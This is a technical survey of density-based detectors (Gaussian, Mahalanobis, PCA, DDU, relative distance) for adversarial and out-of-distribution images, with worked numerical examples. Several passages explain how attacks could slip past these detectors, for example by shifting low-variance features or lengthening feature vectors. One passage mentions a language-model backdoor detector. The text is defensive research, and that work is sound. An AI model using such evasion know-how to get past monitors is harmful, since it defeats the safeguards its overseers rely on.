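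If an attack shifts a truck's second feature by 6 and leaves the first unchanged, the squared Mahalanobis distance increases by 36/0.4 = 90 in the full space but does not change after PCA. The classifier's last layer still receives the second feature, so the shift can change the label without changing the PCA score if the layer's weights on that feature are large enough. This is a serious weakness if attacks tend to move features along low-variance directions.

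Ndiour and colleagues address the problem in two ways. One is to run PCA separately on each class, so that the gaps between classes no longer count as variance. This needs enough pictures per class, and they consider a single PCA for all classes more attractive when classes are small or numerous. Their other measure is a second score, the reconstruction error. It maps the reduced features back into the original space and takes the Euclidean distance from the original features:

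e(x) = ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖

Here f̂(x) is the reconstructed feature vector. For the attacked truck, the reconstruction sets the second feature back to 0, so the error is 6. Clean trucks typically have an error of about 0.6. Neither score replaces the other, because the log-likelihood measures how unusual a picture is within the retained directions and the reconstruction error measures how far it lies outside them.

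Ndiour and colleagues tested only OOD inputs. With SVHN as the OOD set for the CIFAR-10 network, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 96.7% at the layer closest to the output, compared with 95.0% for the log-likelihood after PCA and 95.2% for tied Gaussians without PCA. One layer further in, reconstruction error fell to 48.5%, no better than guessing, while the log-likelihood reached 88.8%. Kernel PCA, which can follow curved surfaces, brought both scores to about 92% at that layer. The largest gains over tied Gaussians were around 13 points, but the PCA models also had a separate covariance for each class, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two changes helped. They also used a separate set of OOD images to choose settings such as how much variance to keep, so the method still uses some outlier data.

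Cutting the CIFAR-100 training data to 20%, or about 100 images per class, lowered AUROC by less than one point in most cases, but occasionally by more than five points.

Shrinkage keeps all the features and mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one, T:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ_c + α T, with α between 0 and 1

If T is the average variance times the identity matrix, every direction gets some variance, so the inverse always exists. For example, estimated variances of 4, 1 and 0 have an average of 1.67, and with α = 0.1 they become 3.77, 1.07 and 0.17. The main drawback is that shrinkage raises the smallest variances, which makes the score less sensitive to movement in those directions. The modeller also has to choose α, for instance by testing which value makes held-out clean pictures most probable.

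T can also be the tied matrix, which gives a compromise between tied and separate covariances. In the earlier example, the variance was 0.67 for trucks and 10.67 for ships, and the tied variance was 5.67. With α = 0.5, the variances become 3.17 for trucks and 8.17 for ships. The squared distance of the picture halfway between the two means is then 2.8 from the trucks and 1.1 from the ships, instead of 13.5 and 0.8. If the tied matrix is singular, as it would be for the 512 features with rank 85, the mixture is still singular.

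A diagonal covariance matrix is invertible as long as every feature varies, but it ignores correlations between features. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Under the full covariance matrix, a picture at (1, 1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.05, while one at (1, −1), which goes against the correlation, has a squared distance of 20. Under a diagonal matrix, both have a squared distance of 2. An attack can therefore go unnoticed if it produces a combination of features that never occurs in clean pictures but keeps each feature in its usual range. A mixture of several diagonal Gaussians can capture part of the correlation by placing components along the direction in which the features vary together.

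### Training the features to be Gaussian

Instead of simplifying the model, one can change the features until a simple model fits them. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* does this with a Gaussian-mixture (GM) loss, which replaces the usual softmax loss during training. Each of the K classes has a Gaussian with its own mean, and the covariance is fixed at the identity matrix, so there are no covariance parameters to estimate. For a picture with features f and true class y, the loss is

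−log [ N(f | μ_y, I) / (sum of N(f | μ_k, I) over all classes k) ] + λ · (1/K) · sum of ‖f − μ_k‖² over all classes k

The first term rewards correct classification but would not make the features Gaussian on its own, because it depends only on which class means are closer. A truck image whose features lie 20 units from the truck mean and 25 from the ship mean gets a probability of almost exactly 1 for truck, although a Gaussian with variance 1 would hardly ever produce a point that far out. The second term pulls the features towards their class means. It comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, because maximising the likelihood directly has a degenerate solution in which the features either all collapse to zero or grow without limit. In theory, the combined loss is lowest when all the class means are equally far apart.

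The researchers tested the GM loss on attacks, but they scored the images with a kernel density rather than with the Gaussians. On CIFAR-10, under attacks unaware of the detector, the kernel density's AUROC rose from 71.2% with an ordinary network to 99.3% with the GM loss for FGSM, and from 60.2% to 98.6% for BIM. So the training made the features much easier to model, but these results don't show whether the Gaussians themselves fit well enough to serve as the score.

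They also ran a version of the CW attack that targets both the classifier and the kernel density. The AUROC was 53.8% for the ordinary network and 84.3% for the one trained with the GM loss. The attack still succeeded 70.1% of the time, down from 100%, where success meant getting the target label with a density at least as high as that of the median training picture. The 84.3% AUROC and the 70.1% success rate are hard to reconcile. If 70% of the attacked pictures have densities that high, and clean test pictures are no denser than the training pictures, the AUROC can't be much above 65%. The success rate is the more cautious figure.

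### Keeping distances in feature space

Mukhoti and colleagues leave the softmax loss in place and constrain the network instead. They are concerned about feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, so that no density model could tell them apart. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), tries to keep distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

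K_L · d(x_1, x_2) ≤ d(f(x_1), f(x_2)) ≤ K_U · d(x_1, x_2)

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, support the lower bound. Spectral normalisation supports the upper bound by limiting how much a layer's weights can stretch any vector. After training, DDU fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class's features. It uses the density to measure how unfamiliar an input is and the softmax entropy to measure ambiguity between known classes.

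On CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set, DDU had an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary network's softmax entropy and 97.7% for an ensemble of five networks. Without spectral normalisation, the feature density still had 96.1%. On CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation raised the AUROC from 78.1% to 83.1% with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, but with SVHN the AUROC was 87.5% with or without it. The type of network seems to matter more. On Dirty-MNIST with pictures of clothing as the OOD set, DDU had 99.9%, while the feature densities of two older networks without residual connections had 71.4% and 89.0%.

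The shortage of data remains with DDU. In the CIFAR-100 test, each class has only 500 training pictures, while the network, a Wide-ResNet, normally ends in 640 features. Each class covariance is then estimated from fewer pictures than features, which makes it singular, so the fit needs some correction, such as a small constant added to the diagonal.

These DDU tests used OOD inputs and ordinary image corruptions, not attacks. The ImageNet-O test set comes from a paper on "natural adversarial examples", but its pictures are unaltered photographs. DDU reached only 59.4% on it with a ResNet-50, against 50.7% for softmax entropy. The OOD results may not carry over to attacks, because preserving distances helps with inputs that are far from the training data, whereas an adversarial example is by definition close to a clean picture. The upper bound even limits how far a small change to the pixels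 can move the features.

DDU is still used as a standard method, and the uncertainty-estimation library *probly* (2026) includes it. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) projects and normalises features from intermediate layers, reduces them further with PCA, and then fits the same kind of Gaussians to them.

### Normalising the features of a finished network

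Retraining is often impractical for large networks, so Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, change only the features of a trained network. They divide each feature vector by its length, f/‖f‖, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). They then estimate the class means and a tied covariance from the normalised training features, and normalise the features of new images before scoring them.

In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all samples have almost the same length, close to √(‖μ‖² + the sum of the variances). Müller and Hein found that real feature vectors from SwinV2-B, an ImageNet classifier with 1,024 features, varied in length far more than fitted Gaussians would allow, both within and between classes. Longer vectors got larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the image was out-of-distribution. Single-colour images often produce short vectors, so they tended to pass as in-distribution.

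Normalisation also made the class variances more alike, which a tied covariance requires. For SwinV2-B, a measure of how far the class variances differ from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. It stayed at 0.05 for a network whose features were already close to Gaussian.

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD sets. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images, then counted the share of OOD images that pass. They call this share the false-positive rate because they treat ordinary images as the positive class. Normalisation reduced it from 42.5% to 34.9% on average, and from 41.6% to 26.7% for SwinV2-B. It did not help three of the networks, two of which already had well-behaved feature lengths. On CIFAR-100, the average over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

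The experiments cover OOD inputs, but normalisation could do harm under attack. A feature vector that points in the same direction as a typical truck's but is three times as long makes the softmax nearly certain. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance would normally flag this vector, but normalisation makes it identical to the typical truck's. An attacker who lengthens the features to make the network overconfident would therefore escape detection.

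## From fitted distributions to an uncertainty score

After fitting the distributions, the defender scores a new picture in four steps.

1. Run the picture through the network and record its features at the chosen layer, with the same pooling and PCA as during fitting.
2. Compute the log-density of those features under each class's distribution.
3. Reduce these values, one per class, to a single score.
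4. Flag the picture if the score falls below a threshold.

None of this changes the classifier or the label it assigns.

### The full Gaussian log-likelihood

The logarithm of the Gaussian density for class c is

log N(f | μ_c, Σ_c) = −½ [ n log 2π + log det(Σ_c) + (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f − μ_c) ]

The term n log 2π is the same for every picture and every class, so it never affects a comparison. With a tied covariance, the log-determinant is also the same for every class, and only the squared Mahalanobis distance matters. Ahuja and colleagues point out that with separate covariances, the score must use the full log-likelihood rather than the distance alone.

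Suppose there are two features. Class A has mean (0, 0) and the identity matrix I as its covariance, and class B has mean (6, 0) and covariance 4I. A picture at (2.4, 0) has a squared distance of 2.4² = 5.76 from A and 3.6²/4 = 3.24 from B, so it is closer to B by this measure. The determinants of the covariances are 1 and 16, with logarithms 0 and 2.77. Adding these to the squared distances gives 5.76 for A and 6.01 for B, and the lower total means the picture is slightly more probable under A. The log-determinant accounts for the fact that B is twice as wide as A in both directions, so it spreads the same total probability over four times the area and its peak is only a quarter as high.

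The log-determinant term matters more when there are more features. If one class's variances are 10% larger than another's in all 512 directions, the two log-determinants differ by 512 · log 1.1 ≈ 49. By comparison, the squared distances of clean pictures from their own class mean have a standard deviation of about 32.

Some detectors drop the term anyway. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a covariance for each class but scores an input by its smallest Mahalanobis distance to any class. In the example, the picture at (2.4, 0) gets a score of 3.24 from the wrong class, because this distance makes unusual inputs look close to widely spread classes.

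With the distance, however, a single threshold can give every class the same false-alarm rate. If the features are Gaussian with known means and covariances, the squared distance from a picture's own class mean has the same distribution in every class. With two features, 99% of pictures fall below 9.21, so this threshold flags 1% of A and 1% of B. If we apply the same threshold to the squared distance plus the log-determinant, it still flags 1% of A but 4% of B, because the log-determinant adds 2.77 for every picture in B. A single threshold on the log-likelihood therefore produces more false alarms in the more varied classes.

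### Scoring a mixture

The log-likelihood of a GMM is the logarithm of a weighted sum of densities:

log p(f | c) = log [ π_1 N(f | μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_M N(f | μ_M, Σ_M) ]

Ahuja and colleagues call it "a weighted sum of exponential terms", which describes the density before taking the logarithm. The order of summing and taking the logarithm matters. Suppose the truck mixture has one component for pickups and one for lorries, with equal weights, and a picture of a pickup has a density of 0.1 under the first and 10⁻¹⁰ under the second. The logarithm of the weighted sum is log 0.05 = −3.0. The weighted sum of the logarithms is −12.7, which would make an ordinary pickup look suspicious because it has a low density under the lorry component.

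With hundreds of features, a log-density of −1,000 is quite possible, and a computer rounds e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to zero. Software avoids this by factoring out the largest term. If the two weighted log-densities are −1,000 and −1,002, the result is −1,000 + log(1 + e⁻²) = −999.87.

### From one value per class to a single score

Detectors reduce the class values to one score in different ways:

- best class: the largest log p(f | c) over all classes
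- predicted class: log p(f | ĉ), where ĉ is the label the network gives
- sum over classes: log [ β_1 p(f | 1) + … + β_K p(f | K) ], where β_c is the prior of class c

Lee and colleagues score an input by its best-fitting class, which with tied covariances is the class at the smallest Mahalanobis distance. Researchers still run their detector this way as a baseline, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, I-defender uses the predicted class.

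*Resisting Adversarial Attacks using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2018) combines two of the rules. Its defence compresses each picture into a short code and fits one Gaussian per class to the codes. In principle it rejects pictures whose code is improbable under the whole mixture, the sum over classes, but in practice it measures the distance to the centre of the predicted class.

The table shows log-likelihoods for classes A and B from the example above, with equal priors.

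| Features and the network's label | Best class | Predicted class | Sum over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), labelled A | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| (1, 0), labelled B | −2.3 | −6.3 | −3.0 |
| (20, 0), labelled B | −27.7 | −27.7 | −28.4 |

The point at (1, 0) could be an attacked picture whose features in an inner layer still resemble its true class, A, even though later layers label it B. It fits A so well that the best-class score and the sum are both ordinary. Its squared distance under B is 6.25, just above the 5.99 that 95% of B's pictures stay below, so the predicted-class rule would flag it at a 5% false-positive rate. The predicted-class rule is therefore better suited to attacks that leave a layer's features close to the original class. If the features lie far from every class, as at (20, 0), the choice of rule hardly matters.

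In some designs the best class and the predicted class are always the same. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) describes a network that assigns each input to the class with the nearest Gaussian and flags the input if it is too far from that Gaussian's mean.

The best-class score and the sum are also close in general. With K equally common classes, the sum is never above the best-class score and at most log K below it. For ten classes, log K is 2.3, whereas the log-likelihoods of clean pictures with 512 Gaussian features have a standard deviation of about 16, so the two rules will rank pictures almost identically.

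Neither Ahuja and colleagues nor Ndiour and colleagues, in the follow-up, specify which rule they used. Both papers give the log-likelihood for one class's distribution and then report results for "the" log-likelihood score. They most likely used the best class, since they classify pictures by comparing the class likelihoods and present Lee and colleagues' closest-class score as the baseline. Not knowing the rule doesn't undermine their comparison of the three distributions if they used one rule throughout, but someone who repeats the experiment with the predicted class could get different numbers.

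Bayes' rule divides by the sum over classes, so the class probabilities don't show how large that sum is. At (20, 0), the squared distances are 400 from A and 49 from B, and the probability of B is 1 to more than 70 decimal places. Yet 49 is far above the 99% limit of 9.21, so the point fits both classes badly, and only the density shows this.

### Combining layers

Ahuja and colleagues score each layer separately and report a result for each, so anyone deploying the method has to pick a layer in advance or combine the scores.

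Adding the layers' log-likelihoods would be correct if features in different layers were independent within each class, but each layer computes its output from the one before, so the sum counts the same anomaly several times. Layers with more features would also tend to dominate the total, because a clean image's squared distance averages about 64 in a layer with 64 features and about 512 in a layer with 512.

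Lee and colleagues use a weighted sum instead. If M_ℓ is the best-class score at layer ℓ, the combined score is

α_1 M_1 + α_2 M_2 + … + α_L M_L

Logistic regression fits the weights. It adds a constant to the weighted sum, passes the result t through 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known labels as well as possible. A layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero.

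To get labels for the regression in their attack experiments, Lee and colleagues set aside 10% of the test pictures and used clean, attacked and randomly noisy versions of them. The noisy versions presumably keep the regression from classifying noise alone as an attack. The final detector is therefore usually tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on. When Lee and colleagues trained the weights on FGSM alone, the AUROC for DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 ResNet fell from 91.6% to 78.1%. Ndiour and colleagues suggest training such a regression on a separate set of OOD images, which avoids the need for attacked examples but still requires a guess at what unusual inputs look like.

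Their procedure also finds the closest class separately at each layer. An attacked image of a ship might be close to the ship class in an early layer and to the truck class in the last one, and so score well at both. The weighted sum of the layer scores doesn't show that the closest classes were different.

### Preprocessing the input

Lee and colleagues also nudge each picture before scoring it. They find the closest class ĉ and move every pixel by a small ε in the direction that reduces the distance to it:

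x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ (f(x) − μ_ĉ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_ĉ))

They then compute the score from x̂. The formula resembles FGSM, but it makes the picture look more normal instead of less. It does this to suspicious and clean pictures alike, so it only helps if clean pictures improve more, which nothing guarantees. If the network were linear with a single feature, every picture's feature would move towards the mean by the same amount, and the ranking would stay the same except very close to the mean. The case for the step is that it worked in their experiments. They choose ε from a list between 0 and 0.2 using the same labelled examples as for the weights, and they repeat the step for each layer, which adds computation to every prediction.

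Lee and colleagues measured the effect of both additions on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set:

| Score | AUROC | SVHN images detected at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9% | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.9% | 54.5% |
| with preprocessing | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| with several layers | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| with both | 99.1% | 96.4% |

The Gaussian model alone still missed nearly half of the SVHN images, and much of the final result comes from the additions. These were tuned on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the last three rows show how well the method can work when the defender has examples of the inputs to expect.

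### Setting the threshold

If the features were Gaussian and their parameters were known, the threshold could be calculated from theory. For 512 features, 99% of squared distances would fall below 589. But if the covariance matrix were estimated from 5,000 pictures, the estimation errors described earlier would put the squared distances of roughly 30% of new clean pictures above that threshold.

The threshold is safer to set at the desired percentile of scores from clean pictures that played no part in training or fitting. For a 5% false-positive rate with 1,000 such pictures, it is about the 50th lowest score. This works for any score, however badly the Gaussians fit, but it does not work with the fitting data. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) calibrated a detector on its fitting data, and that detector had the 77% false-positive rate mentioned earlier.

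*InstantForget* (2026), a method for disarming backdoors (hidden triggers that someone planted during training), includes a guarantee for this procedure. If q is the intended false-positive rate and n the number of held-out pictures, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is at most

q + √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

For q = 5% and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.3% with n = 1,000 pictures and 6.4% with n = 10,000. The bound is cautious, since with 1,000 pictures the true rate will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it holds even for a score that detects no attacks.

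A separate threshold for each predicted class removes the imbalance between narrow and wide classes. If the detector also scores each picture under its predicted class, the log-determinant no longer matters, because it shifts that class's scores and threshold equally. But each class then has fewer pictures to calibrate on. If the threshold is the most extreme of 20 clean scores, the class's true false-positive rate has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 14%. *Learning to Verify* (2026), whose score comes from a second network instead of a density, uses a threshold shared by all classes when a class has fewer than 20 calibration pictures. Its false-positive rates were 5.6% on CIFAR-10, 5.1% on SVHN and 5.3% on STL-10, another ten-class image set.

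All of this assumes that future clean inputs resemble the calibration set. *SpecGuard* (2026) shows how this assumption can fail for a language-model backdoor detector that measures how often a large model accepts the words a smaller model proposes. The average rate on clean inputs was 0.83 for maths problems but about 0.68 for summarising news. A threshold set on the maths problems could flag many harmless summaries, even though inputs with the trigger scored far below both averages and the score still separated them from clean inputs. An image detector could fail in the same way after a change of camera or lighting.

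### When attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 98% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and the detector flags 98 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean inputs, which is 4,995. Only 98 of the 5,093 alarms, about 2%, are real.

If half the inputs were attacks, 95% of the alarms would be real. Test sets often have about this balance, and Lee and colleagues explicitly assume it in the "detection accuracy" they report. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, while still catching 98% of attacks, for half its alarms to be real, and we can't tell from an AUROC whether it can achieve that.

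Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Miller and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should slow down, pull over and wait for instructions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a car that checks one image per second would raise 180 false alarms an hour. They also give the example of taking a second medical scan, which is less disruptive. In the calculation above there are 51 false alarms for every real one, so acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 51 times as much harm as a false alarm.

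The absence of an alarm is more informative. Only 2 of the 94,907 inputs that pass are attacks, so passing lowers the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 47,000. These figures apply to attacks like those tested, not to ones designed to avoid an alarm.

### Why the score is not a probability of error

A confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right, so that 90% of predictions made with confidence 0.9 are correct. A log-likelihood can't be calibrated in this sense because it isn't a probability. It also depends on the units of the features. Multiplying all 512 features by ten lowers every log-likelihood by 512 · log 10 ≈ 1,179 without changing the pictures, their labels or their ranking.

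Converting the distance into a tail probability doesn't solve the problem. For the picture at (20, 0), this gives e^(−49/2), or about 2 in 100 billion. That is how often a member of B would lie at least that far out if the Gaussian were exactly right, not the chance that the label is wrong. A truck photographed in fog can be labelled correctly despite its very unusual features, and a picture halfway between two overlapping classes can be mislabelled even though its features are ordinary.

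To turn the score into a probability, the defender needs labelled examples, which Lee and colleagues used to fit a logistic regression. Its output estimates the probability that a picture is an attack, not that its label is wrong, and depends on the share of attacks in the training examples. If half of those examples were attacks, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only one input in 1,000 is an attack in use, the same output means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. This corrected figure holds only if the real attacks resemble those in the training examples.

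## Why the score can stay informative when softmax fails

A log-likelihood can react to attacks that softmax confidence misses, even though it is not a probability of error. The usual explanation is that attacks move features into regions where natural images have none. *Provable Adversarial Detection* still gives this reason for the Mahalanobis detector in 2026, stating that perturbations "typically push samples away from the natural data manifold", the region where natural inputs lie. The evidence supports only part of this hypothesis.

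### What the density adds to softmax

Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule and rearranging splits the log-likelihood into three terms:

log p(f | c) = log p(c | f) + log p(f) − log p(c)

The first term is the log-probability of the class given the features, which softmax estimates. The last is the log of the class's prior, which does not depend on the picture. The middle term, log p(f), measures how common the features are among pictures of all classes, which softmax confidence does not measure.

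In the earlier example of trucks and ships, the two classes have equal priors, and a single feature has variance 2 in both, with mean 0 for trucks and 4 for ships. The table shows three pictures that the network labels as ships.

| Feature value | Probability of ship | Log of that probability | log p(f) | Log-likelihood for ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, the ship mean | 0.982 | −0.02 | −1.94 | −1.27 |
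| 2.1, just past the boundary | 0.550 | −0.60 | −2.26 | −2.17 |
| 8, far past the ship mean | 0.99999 | 0.00 | −5.96 | −5.27 |

In each row, the log-likelihood is the sum of the two columns before it plus 0.69 (−log ½). The picture at 8 gets a higher softmax confidence than an ordinary ship, although only 0.5% of ships lie that far from their mean. The picture at 2.1 has an ordinary density, since about 18% of ships lie at least as far out. However, only about 2% of clean pictures get a softmax confidence as low as it does. At a 5% false-positive rate, the density would therefore flag only the picture at 8, and softmax confidence would flag only the picture at 2.1.

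With hundreds of features, log p(f) dominates the score. If the network's label is also the most probable of ten classes under the fitted densities, log p(c | f) lies between −2.3 and 0, while the log-likelihoods of clean pictures vary far more. The exception is when the most probable class under the densities differs from the network's label. The densities can then give that label a tiny probability even though softmax gives it nearly 1. Miller and colleagues' detector is designed to detect this mismatch.

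Many different images can have the same features, so an image with an ordinary log p(f) can still be unusual. Lee and colleagues generated images by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, but the network assigned them to that class.

### Where attacks move the features

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and its objective doesn't stop the features from moving past the wrong class's cluster, like the picture at 8. DeepFool and low-confidence CW attacks stop near the boundary, like the picture at 2.1. An attack could also stop in the middle of the wrong cluster, at 4, where neither softmax nor the density would show anything unusual.

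Borji provides strong evidence that features can become abnormal while softmax stays confident. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a 5% false-positive rate, a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98% of PGD images, while softmax confidence flagged none. On unattacked SVHN images, the detector flagged 70% and softmax confidence flagged 53%, so softmax confidence was somewhat useful when no attacker had manipulated it.

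Borji also made images with the opposite goal, changing pictures so heavily that people could hardly recognise them while minimising the loss for the correct class. At the largest changes, five volunteers named the right class about 8% of the time, while the network was always right with a confidence near 1. Softmax confidence flagged none of these images, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. These images separate the two terms well because the label is correct and only the features are unusual. On a small Vision Transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43–50% of such images. All these detection rates are for detector-unaware attacks.

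A detector that compares only the directions of feature vectors never flagged the heavily altered images on the ResNet. We would expect this if the attack mainly made the vectors longer. It would also happen if the attack moved the features slightly in directions where clean features hardly vary, because such movements barely change the angle.

Other evidence contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), by Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, follows a few MNIST digits through the steps of BIM. The kernel density under the correct class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, so the features were moving into the wrong cluster. The paper warns that density may not work when an attacked picture ends up very near the wrong class's data, which happened often on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues cite a test by Carlini and Wagner in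 which 80% of CW images had a higher kernel density than the pictures they came from.

A kernel density uses a single width in all directions, so it changes little when features move slightly in directions where clean features barely vary, whereas the Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to such movements.

### Detection without class labels

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined which feature directions matter for detection. They doubted the official explanation because it implausibly assumes that all classes share the same covariance. The last layer computes inner products between features and class weights, so each class's features tend to spread along their own ray from the origin, and classes on different rays cannot have the same covariance. In a network with two final features, trained on MNIST, the fitted Gaussians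 described the classes poorly.

One experiment used the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After the nearest class mean was subtracted from each image's features, a few PCA components explained nearly all the variance of the clean images. SVHN and FGSM images varied more than clean ones, even along the components where clean images varied very little.

Those components are nearly useless for classification. In a separate PCA that did not subtract class means, logistic regression on the first nine components classified 94.1% of pictures correctly, the same as with all 512. With only components 10 to 512, accuracy fell to 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

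To see which components detect anomalies, Kamoi and Kobayashi computed the Mahalanobis distance from a subset S of them:

Δ²_S = sum of y_i²/λ_i over the components i in S

Here y_i is the picture's position along component i, measured from the mean, and λ_i is the variance of that component. With SVHN as the OOD set and only the final features, the AUROC was 88.09% for components 1 to 9 and 94.05% for components 10 to 512. The full distance scored 93.92%, so including the first nine components did not improve detection.

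Small feature shifts can matter because the squared distance adds them up. If an attack shifts a picture's features by half a standard deviation in each of 500 directions, no single shift is unusual, but the squared distance rises by 500 · 0.25 = 125, about four times its standard deviation among clean pictures. The attacker doesn't need these shifts to change the label, and they may be a side effect of changing the pixels.

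This adds to the earlier concern about PCA, but it doesn't prove that Ahuja and colleagues' version loses the useful directions. The first nine components in the experiment above explain only about 70% of the variance, so their PCA would keep many of components 10 to 512.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then dropped the class labels altogether. They fitted one Gaussian to all training features and measured the distance from the overall mean. For the tests on attacks, they kept the rest of Lee and colleagues' method, including preprocessing, several layers and a logistic regression trained on the attack in question. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent:

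| Network, data and attack | Class-conditional | Label-free | Label-free, components 10 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, FGSM | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, BIM | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 83.4 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, CW | 84.9 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 85.3 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, CW | 92.0 | 90.4 | 90.2 |

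Over all 24 combinations of two networks, three datasets and four attacks, the class-conditional score was only about one point better than the label-free score on average. The label-free score detects attacks nearly as well, so the success of Lee and colleagues' detector is little evidence for its class-conditional model.

Much of this agreement follows from algebra. The covariance of all the training features is the tied covariance plus the covariance of the class means, and ten class means can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions. If we rescale the features so that the tied covariance is the identity matrix, every class has the same mean and variance in the directions perpendicular to those nine. A picture's deviation in these perpendicular directions adds the same amount to the class-conditional distance and the label-free one, so with 512 features, the two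 distances can differ in at most nine of the 512 directions. The tied model contains little class information, so removing that information has little effect. The argument doesn't apply to separate covariances or mixtures, where the classes can differ in every direction, and Kamoi and Kobayashi did not test those.

The class information did help against attacks that make small changes. The average lead was 3.1 points on DeepFool, though mostly because of one network and dataset, and 1.2 points on CW. There was no lead on FGSM or BIM. This could happen because, as in the truck and ship example, the overall mean is 2, exactly on the boundary, so the label-free Gaussian treats a picture there as the most normal.

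DeepFool and CW images were also harder to detect than FGSM and BIM images with both scores. This is consistent with DeepFool and CW stopping near the decision boundary, but another possible explanation is that their smaller pixel changes disturb the low-variance directions less. The AUROCs don't distinguish between these explanations.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also added a softmax-based score called ODIN to the logistic regression. This improved most of the OOD results but made the detector less reliable under attack. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a regression trained on FGSM detected BIM with an AUROC of 98.1% without ODIN and 9.0% with it. A likely reason is that the two attacks changed confidence in opposite directions, so the pattern learned from FGSM was reversed for BIM.

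The low-variance directions are not always so useful. In networks that classify by distance to a few examples of each class, the Euclidean distance sometimes worked better than the Mahalanobis distance. One such network, trained on handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset and tested with a different set of characters as the OOD inputs, had an AUROC of 72.4% with the Euclidean distance and 57.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore advise caution with new architectures.

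### Subtracting the label-free term

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, went the other way and removed the label-free part. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data in style and differ only in what they show, such as CIFAR-10 pictures given to a network trained on CIFAR-100. Their relative Mahalanobis distance is

RMD_c(f) = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) − (f − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (f − μ_0)

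where μ_0 and Σ_0 are the mean and covariance of all training features regardless of class. The uncertainty score is the smallest RMD_c over all classes. Up to constants, it is a likelihood ratio between the class's Gaussian and the label-free one.

Ren and colleagues found that the 120 directions with the most variance separated CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 pictures. In the other directions, the two groups had similar distances, and these made up much of the total and hid the difference. Subtracting the label-free distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, slightly above softmax confidence at 80.1%. On a task with bacterial DNA sequences, subtraction raised it from 53.1% to 69.0%. For a large pretrained Vision Transformer, the gain disappeared after further training on CIFAR-100, when the plain distance scored 94.4% and the distance after subtraction scored 93.1%.

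Kamoi and Kobayashi found the low-variance directions useful, while Ren and colleagues found them a nuisance, but they studied different inputs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images come from similar sources and have similar fine detail, so their features deviate equally little along those directions. The features of house-number images and attacked images deviate more.

The relative distance could therefore be a poor choice against attacks. By the algebra above, the subtraction cancels every direction that the tied model does not use to tell classes apart, leaving at most 9 directions for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. Suppose the trucks and ships have a second feature with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, and an attack shifts it from 0 to 5. The plain and label-free squared distances both rise by 25, so the relative distance stays the same.

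In the decomposition, subtracting the exact log p(f) from the log-likelihood leaves log p(c | f) − log p(c), which again depends on the class probability that softmax estimates. The relative distance avoids this problem because its single Gaussian only approximates p(f). In the one-feature example, the overall variance is 6. The picture at 8 has a relative distance of 8 − 6 = 2 for ships, its closest class, compared with −0.67 for a picture at the ship mean, so it still looks somewhat unusual. The relative distance may therefore still detect features that go far past the wrong class, but it does not detect sideways shifts.

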